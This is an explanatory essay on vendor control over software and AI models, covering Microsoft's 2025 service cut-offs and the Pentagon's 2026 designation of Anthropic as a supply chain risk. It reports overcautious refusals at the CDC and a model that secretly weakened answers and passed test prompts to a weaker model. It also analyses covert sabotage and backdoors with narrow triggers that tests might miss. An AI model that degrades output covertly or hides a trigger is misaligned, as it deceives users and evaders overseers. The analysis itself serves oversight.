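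A model that cannot be recalled also protects its users from the vendor. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in, while anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines could keep using it. Nobody can secretly weaken a saved copy either. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, who had objected to Fable 5's hidden limit, called any model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned".

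Researchers also benefit from open weights. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Testers who hold the weights know which model they are testing and can repeat the test years later. Safety research also depends on this access. Peng and colleagues defended two open-weight models, and used one Llama model as their filter and another to write the variations.

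Their experiment also shows that people who run open-weight models can make repairs themselves. A hospital that runs Llama for its staff could collect examples of a new attack, retrain its filter and install it without waiting for Meta. It could even build the kind of internal check that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. The hospital would need skilled staff, which many smaller organisations lack. A bigger difficulty is that these repairs work only if the person running the model wants them. They can protect the hospital from a faulty model or a malicious outsider, but they can't stop someone who downloads the same model to misuse it.

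A developer could reduce the risk by hosting a model for several months before publishing the weights. Users and testers would find some of its flaws, which the developer could correct before the weights became permanent. But any safeguard that depended on filters or account bans would disappear on publication. The model might also become more dangerous later, as people found better ways to use it, and no period of testing before publication can fully rule this out. O'Brien and colleagues gave the possibility of such later danger as a reason to keep control of access.

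## Microsoft's withdrawal of services in 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its own rules by cutting off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's military, after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report about mass surveillance. Earlier that year the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had lost his Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him. Press reports said Microsoft was obeying the government, but Microsoft disputes some of what they reported.

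### What Microsoft could and could not see

The military unit was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked documents suggesting that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

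Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to check the new allegations.

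The second review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data.

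Business records can show how much data a customer stores and which services it pays for, but not whether the data is, for example, phone calls or drone video. Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so its staff did not open the ministry's files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the inquiry therefore never established what the unit had stored or how it used the data.

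Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Any vendor that enforces its terms without reading its customers' data has to rely on others to report misuse. An AI company that monitors prompts is more likely to notice misuse itself, but its customers have less privacy.

Microsoft's managers in Israel may not have been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of the Israeli office was leaving after an investigation into this question. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not mention the departure. The company's remedies include stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously.

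### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It has never published a full list, and in May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, was still asking which services the company had suspended. The ministry kept its cybersecurity services and, according to Globes, its licences for Windows and Office.

Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that a Microsoft executive told the ministry of the decision late in the week before the announcement. But the unit had much longer to prepare, because the August report had come out seven weeks earlier. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. In *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, Emanuel Fabian reports that Israeli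 military officials told him the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the unit probably had enough time to copy the data.

Microsoft may therefore have ended only its own part in the surveillance. It could switch off storage but not recall copies of the recordings, and if the recordings did go to Amazon, Microsoft can no longer see even how much space they take up. The decision may still have caused the unit some trouble. Sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had turned to Azure because military servers alone could not hold so many calls, so it needed another very large supplier.

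### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump issued an order against Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor, over the court's investigation of Israel for war crimes. The order barred US companies from providing services to Khan, according to the New York Times' *Europe's Growing Fear* (2025). In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email. Africanews' version of the report, *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025), cites court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

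In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". This denial is compatible with the press account, since the court could keep its service while one user lost his. Microsoft did not say who had disconnected Khan. Smith would not go into detail either, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

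Later accounts did not settle the matter. Microsoft told Satariano and Smialek (2025), for their New York Times report, that the decision to suspend the account was made in consultation with the court. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and had cut Khan off. Milward replied "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

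Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* indicates that the company returned to its May 2025 wording. Perhaps Microsoft told the court that it could not keep serving Khan, and either Microsoft or the court then disabled the account. That would fit most of what both sides have said, but neither has confirmed it.

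Microsoft had changed its approach by June 2025, before Milward's testimony. Heise online, citing the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, reports that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide for themselves whether a sanctioned employee keeps an account. Microsoft says it did not deactivate the accounts of ICC judges whom the US sanctioned later, according to *European Governments Reconsider Reliance on US Technology Following ICC Sanctions*. It may have had more freedom in Khan's case than it used. But this legal interpretation protects customers only as long as the US government tolerates it, and other companies were more cautious. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge sanctioned in August 2025, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her, according to an Associated Press report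 carried by WOKV.

The court decided not to rely on Microsoft's new policy. *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, a repost of an article from the German newspaper Handelsblatt, describes the court's plan to replace the Microsoft software on its workstations with OpenDesk, a German open-source office package, for fear of reprisals from Trump.

### The same switch for different reasons

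A vendor ends a customer's access to a hosted service by disabling the customer's account or subscription, and its servers then refuse the next login. The vendor takes the same step whether its own ethics team or a government wants the access ended. A vendor that can cut off a customer for misusing its service can therefore also be forced to cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong.

| | Unit 8200 | ICC prosecutor |
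|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Microsoft | The US government chose the target. Who disabled the account is disputed. |
| Grounds | Microsoft's terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians | US sanctions over the court's investigation of Israel |
| Notice | About a week before the announcement, and six weeks after the first press report | Microsoft and the court were in contact from February, and the account had stopped by mid-May |
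| Appeal | To Microsoft, which let the ministry offer evidence that its use was allowed | Against the sanctions themselves, to the US government or its courts |
| What continued | Other services to the ministry | Services to the rest of the court |

Neither customer could appeal Microsoft's decision to an independent judge as part of the process. In the Israeli case, Microsoft wrote the rule, paid for the investigation, made the decision and heard the ministry's reply. Khan's problem was different, because persuading Microsoft that he had done nothing wrong would not have lifted the sanctions.

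In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) nevertheless sees value in a vendor's power to refuse service. Courts and official watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, so a technology company may be the only outsider able to stop an abusive programme. Berger also worries about how companies will use this power. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, it is unclear why Unit 8200 should keep Word and Windows.

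Berger suggests that US lawmakers might consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions, but warns that they could act too hastily. That would provide some outside control, but it would also make the two kinds of cut-off more alike, because a foreign customer would depend on the US government's approval even when the vendor was applying its own ethics policy. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, if cut-offs become common, though by 2026 the US military was worried that an American supplier might cut it off.

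### Contracts that forbid a cut-off

In 2022, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German human rights laws could lead to orders to "prevent or restrict services", but Unit 8200 still went ahead with Azure.

Israel's main government cloud contract, a 2021 deal with Google and Amazon called Nimbus, gives it much more protection. The companies may not suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* adds that they may not do so even if they change their policies. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

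By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Google and Amazon, according to estimates in Globes, and the ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale. Microsoft's withdrawal of services thus seems to have helped competitors that had agreed not to withdraw theirs. Under a clause like the one in Nimbus, the customer still receives security updates, since the vendor keeps running and repairing the service, but the people whom the terms of service were meant to protect are harmed. Such a clause also cannot cancel an order from the vendor's own government, because it is only a contract between the vendor and its customer.

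European customers were mostly worried about such orders. Fortune reports that in April 2025 Smith promised Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to stop cloud operations in Europe, including in court. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft had also promised in its contracts to support customers and was willing to defend government customers in US courts. Updates would continue if a judge suspended the order during the case. Otherwise, even if Microsoft won a year later, a hospital or tax office would have gone without updates in the meantime.

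### Keeping a service running without its vendor

Another approach is to have a European company take over. In November 2025 Microsoft and the German software company SAP agreed that SAP would keep Microsoft's services running for government users of its Delos Cloud in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions (Bloomberg, *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown*, 2025). But repairing the services would be harder than running them, and if an order also stopped Microsoft from sending updates, SAP would need the source code, the right to change it and engineers who understood it well enough to write fixes.

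Customers can also host the service themselves. Milward pointed the MPs to Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". The time limit matters because a disconnected system does not receive updates automatically. Staff can install them manually, but only while the vendor is willing and allowed to supply them.

In Di Tizio and colleagues' study of Windows software, most hacking campaigns could have succeeded against a company that installed updates three months late. A government that kept using its office software without updates during a long dispute could be just as exposed. The risk would probably be lower on a system with no internet connection, which attackers would find harder to reach, but email would be of little use on such a system.

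A locally hosted AI model would age in a similar way. Its weights would keep producing the same answers, but the customer would get no new filters when people found ways round the old ones, and the software that runs the model would still need security fixes.

A second supplier avoids this problem, because each vendor continues to update its own product. However, the customer has to configure and secure both, and can easily leave an unused backup unpatched. The second supplier must also be beyond the reach of whoever might cut off the first. Euronews (2026) reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge under US sanctions, cannot use most credit cards even in Europe, because the American companies Visa and Mastercard dominate the market. Khan could move to Proton because it is Swiss, whereas another American email provider would have faced the same order as Microsoft.

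The court's planned move to OpenDesk should reduce its dependence on any one vendor, since anyone may inspect and repair open-source software. But the court would need its own staff or a contractor to track newly discovered flaws, test fixes and install them promptly, which Microsoft does for customers of its hosted services. A small institution that did this badly could become more vulnerable to ordinary hackers while reducing its exposure to the US government.

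## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. It feared, among other things, that Anthropic might switch off or alter its Claude models during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing that, and the department's lawyers later argued that the danger lay in future versions, which Anthropic could corrupt before delivery. Two federal courts reviewed the decision under different laws, and one ruled for Anthropic while the other ruled against it.

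### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history of the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

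In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

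On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 PM on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed formal designations on March 3, and the department told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

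Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within hours or days. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that relied on it. The department had feared that government users would lose Claude abruptly, and they did, but on the president's orders. Lin suspended those orders on March 26.

### What Anthropic could do to a model after delivery

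Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the department's risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo is dated March 2, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. The table compares his main concerns with the evidence before Lin.

| Michael's concern | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. | Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor. After that it cannot access the model or shut it down. |
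| Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during an operation. | A deployed model does not change. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests and approves before use. |
| Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. | A deployed model is static and cannot degrade by itself. |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. | The department and outside cloud companies test each new model. The department's records do not discuss why those tests would miss such things. |
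| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. | Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and has no technical way to enforce its usage terms. |

Much of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. But the department and its contractors run the systems, so they were in the best position to show that Anthropic could access them, and they offered no evidence that it could. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

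Claude Gov was thus a delivered model, so Anthropic could not have cut off a copy already in service the way it cut off Fable 5's users in June.

Michael's worry about drift conflates two problems. A vendor can change a hosted model from month to month, while a delivered model becomes outdated. It lacks information about events after its training, and its skills fall behind those of newer models. The department would face this second problem if it received too few updates, but Michael was worried about what Anthropic might put into the model.

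He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael thought the question raised the possibility that Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it. The incident is some evidence that people at Anthropic cared how the military used Claude, but it does not indicate that they could interfere.

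### From live interference to poisoned versions

The government changed its account of the danger within a week in March. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the department's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. They told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

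Lin saw this as a sign that the department had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. A kinder reading is that the lawyers only dropped the part of Michael's original memo that Anthropic had shown to be wrong. They did not invent the argument they kept, since Michael had already written in the memo that a vendor could make an unapproved change that would be hard to detect. But the part they dropped had been the memo's most alarming claim, and the remaining risk was slower and much more general.

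To sabotage an operation through a new version, Anthropic would have to train the harmful behaviour into a model and keep it hidden while cloud companies and the department tested it. The department would then have to approve the model and install it. After that, Anthropic could not trigger a failure by sending a command, so it would have to train the model in advance to react to something that might come up in use, such as a place name or a type of target. The department would probably notice a crude change, such as a refusal to do any work on autonomous weapons, when it tested the model on its intended uses. It might miss a narrow trigger, and how well a buyer's tests can find one is a hard technical question.

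The department also decides when to install a new version. Lin concluded that worries about future models could not justify an emergency, since the department could have heard Anthropic's answer before installing anything. If a vendor stopped supplying new versions, the old one would keep running. The lack of updates would matter a great deal over a year or two, but the customer would have time to find a replacement.

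The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In its view, Anthropic differed from other vendors because the department no longer trusted it. Michael's memo attributed the loss of trust partly to Anthropic's public statements. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

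Fable 5's hidden limit later gave the department's suspicion a little more support. It showed that Anthropic was willing, in at least one case, to deliberately weaken answers without telling users at the time. But Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the system card, and Fable 5 was a commercial product. The limit also cannot have been a reason for the designation, which came three months earlier. Still, a military buyer could reasonably ask Anthropic to promise in writing never to do the same to Claude Gov.

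### Contract terms, refusals and sabotage

Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give it an "operational veto" and that this alone made the company a supply chain risk under the law. He treats a promise in a contract as a fault in the product. A vendor can restrict a customer in at least three ways, which differ in how the customer learns of the restriction and what it can do about it.

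| | Contractual limit | Trained refusal | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The customer promises not to use the model for certain things. | The vendor trains the model to decline certain requests. | The vendor trains the model to fail or mislead in secret. |
| Example | Anthropic's two limits | Refusals at a US health agency in 2025 | The department produced none. |
| How the customer finds out | By reading the contract | From the refusal, in testing or in use | Perhaps only after something goes wrong |
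| Effect during an operation | None, unless the customer keeps its promise | The model may decline a task that somebody needs done. | The model may fail at the worst moment. |
| Remedy | Negotiate, or buy from someone else | Ask for a model with different training or filters | Remove the product and investigate the vendor |

A contractual limit can still matter in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, an officer who respected the contract might have had to wait for the company's approval before acting. But the officer could also break the contract, and Claude Gov would keep running, because Anthropic could not see the prompts or stop the model. The department could avoid the problem by not signing the contract.

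Refusals are more awkward for a military user, because nobody can negotiate with a model during a task. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts in 2025. A system meant to stop the public from misusing dangerous biology may well obstruct people whose job is to study diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. The episode gives buyers good reason to test a model on their own work and to insist on control over refusals, but it provides little evidence about whether the vendor is hostile.

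Training can make a refusal hard to distinguish from sabotage. Suppose a vendor trains a model not to help select human targets. If the model refuses openly, the user can turn to another tool, but if it appears to help and gives poor answers, the user may act on them. The second design would be sabotage even if the vendor had the same moral reason for both. An honest vendor can make the difference easy to check by listing what it has trained the model to refuse and ensuring that refusals are always visible.

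### "Adversary" and "any person"

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations separately on March 9. The cases went to different courts because Congress requires companies to take disputes under the newer law straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 defence bill, when Congress was worried that global supply chains exposed military computer systems to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" could "sabotage" a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "subvert" it, to spy on it or make it work less well. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also mentions sabotage, but it covers acts by "any person", not only an "adversary", and includes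 the word "manipulate".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| Must the vendor mean harm? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
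| Result | The court set the designation aside. | The designation stands. |

Lin readily decided that Anthropic did not fit the older definition, because the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not subverting anything. The department's own 2012 instructions had described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She also thought the department had not explained why an open disagreement should lead it to fear secret sabotage. Many technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and being stubborn does not make a supplier an adversary.

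She also found serious procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain to Congress which measures he considered. Hegseth wrote to Congress that no such measure was available, but he did not discuss any. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who made the assessment, held a different post. The government admitted that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

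Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Some of her best evidence was the government's behaviour. Three days before Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

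This is strong evidence about the department's motive but a little weaker as evidence about the risk. One agency may sensibly use a model to find software flaws while another keeps it away from weapons. Michael may also have thought that a signed agreement would restore trust. But the email is still hard to explain if the department really feared poisoned models, since a new contract would not have stopped Anthropic from hiding something in the next version.

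### The D.C. Circuit and models "trapped in amber"

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". After Lin ruled in August, the government told the D.C. Circuit that her decision did not help Anthropic. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government's argument that the two designations were "distinct agency actions".

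In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's decision by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. As quoted by Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law but thought the newer one much broader. If any person can be the source of the risk, and "manipulate" includes any deliberate control over how a product works, the vendor need not be an enemy or have a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so he was willing to assume that the company had "noble intentions".

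Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He was right that having a delivered model only postpones the customer's dependence on its vendor. A military that wants the best available AI will have to accept new versions, perhaps several times a year, and the vendor can change what the model will do in each one.

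But the amber argument applies to every vendor of AI models, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also shape each new version through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those descriptions fit all large language models. They are reasons for the department to test models carefully and avoid relying on one supplier, but they do not by themselves explain why it should exclude Anthropic and keep the other vendors.

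The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it publicly supported AI regulation. The majority therefore rejected the free-speech claim. Lin had noticed a difficulty with this explanation. The government had told her it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing. If signing would have been enough, the department was probably more concerned about its freedom to use Claude than about poisoned versions. The government's best answer is that a vendor that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to sabotage some of them. That is plausible, but it treats the contract as evidence of the vendor's motives, which the majority had said did not matter.

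The court also excused the department's failure to give Anthropic advance notice. The department had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. Katsas reasoned that an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference. He also accepted that Hegseth could pass over less intrusive measures and make "a clean break", avoiding a slow, expensive and uncertain inquiry into how each major contractor used Claude.

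Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" can describe honest handling as well as deceit, but she read it in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Clearinghouse mistakenly reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition.

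The majority's broad reading matters for anyone who supplies software updates. A vendor that retrains a filter to block a dangerous request deliberately changes its product to deny the user a function. Anthropic did this when it repaired Fable 5, and security companies do something similar whenever they disable a risky feature. If motive is irrelevant, such repairs seem to fit the definition as easily as an attack does, though the government would still have to decide that the risk was serious enough to act on.

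CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Henderson thought the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

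### When a buyer may turn a vendor away

Neither court doubted that the department could stop buying Claude. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and objects only to the department's use of a law against sabotage. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, and the department could then buy from another vendor, so much of the public argument about whether a company may "veto" military decisions did not address the legal dispute.

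A buyer needs very little evidence, and no proof of dishonesty, to justify choosing another vendor. Suppose the department thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vendor that objects to some of its missions would corrupt a future model, and a 1 in 5,000 chance for a vendor with no objection. If a corrupted model would cause $5 billion in losses, the expected losses are $5 million for the first vendor and $1 million for the second. With these invented figures, the department could justify paying up to $4 million more for the second vendor's model if the two models were equally good.

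The same calculation does not justify a ban that is broader than the risk. A military contractor that uses Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products gives Anthropic no access to a weapon, so forbidding that use imposes a cost and prevents almost nothing. Lin drew this distinction when she allowed the department to drop Anthropic but rejected the wider ban. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than it would lose from one cancelled agreement.

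The department's best practical reason for wanting more than an ordinary refusal to buy is the problem of subcontractors. Even if the department cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude could still reach military systems inside another company's product, and the department might not know. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already have ways of dealing with unsuitable subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. Her first point is less convincing than her second, because the rule she cites exempts off-the-shelf products and applies to companies that the government has already barred or proposed to bar, which is itself a severe step.

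The department could also have tried a narrower rule. It could have told contractors to remove Claude from systems used in combat and to declare any other use. It could have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones while it looked for a replacement. Both steps would have addressed the poisoned-update theory more directly than banning every version, including one the department had been using without complaint. Katsas thought the secretary did not have to consider each use separately, and a simple rule has some advantages in a war. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently considered the existing version safe enough to keep using for up to six months.

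Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the department's side in the D.C. Circuit, makes the buyer's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that courts should review national security claims, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander has to know before an operation which tools will be available. This is a strong argument for settling the limits before signing and for keeping a second supplier, but a weaker one for calling a vendor a saboteur when it has stated its limits openly two years running.

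### OpenAI's agreement with the department

On February 27, as the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI to the Pentagon. Lin's order quotes an internal memo, published by The Information, in which Amodei attacked the deal. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a competitor hours after losing a major customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

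The idea of a safety layer is still a useful test of the department's reasoning. Such a layer usually consists of filters and monitoring around a model. If the vendor runs the filters, it can change them even during an operation. If the filters sit inside the customer's systems and the customer approves each change, the vendor has no more live control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The contract has to specify who can edit the filters, who sees what they flag, and whether a block takes effect before a person can overrule it.

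If OpenAI controlled a layer that blocked some requests, it would have had the technical power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. Such a layer would also seem to fit the D.C. Circuit's idea of manipulating a product to deny its function. If the layer blocked nothing the department wanted to do, Amodei's description would be fair. In either case, the comparison suggests that technical control was not the main difference between the two companies. Anthropic had asked for a promise it could not enforce, and the department treated that as the greater threat.

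The department may have had sensible reasons for this. It can test a filter and negotiate over what the filter blocks, while a broad phrase such as "mass surveillance" can still be disputed long after both sides have signed. A filter is also less likely to embarrass the department in public. But a filter under the vendor's control raises a supply-chain concern that a written promise does not, because it changes the customer's software.

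### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier cases, and that the department had skipped the notice Congress required.

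Legal commentators have focused on the word "manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had indicated what kinds of threat it meant. Anthropic's own brief also cites a dictionary, for "manipulation", so the stronger point is that Congress placed "manipulate" in a list that begins with deliberate attacks.

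On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case. The court had apparently not yet decided whether to do so. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and judges may be more reluctant to overrule the military than other parts of the government. Unless the court intervenes, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law even though Lin has struck down the designation under the older one.

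## Whether a buyer's tests can find a hidden change

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned version of Claude, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss it. Anyone who installs a new model faces a similar risk, because a vendor, an employee or an intruder could plant a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

What a test can find depends heavily on what the tester can examine. Customers of a hosted model can usually only send prompts and read the answers. Someone who has the weights can also study the calculations inside the model. The vendor can also check those calculations against the training data and earlier versions of the model.

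### What the mathematics rules out

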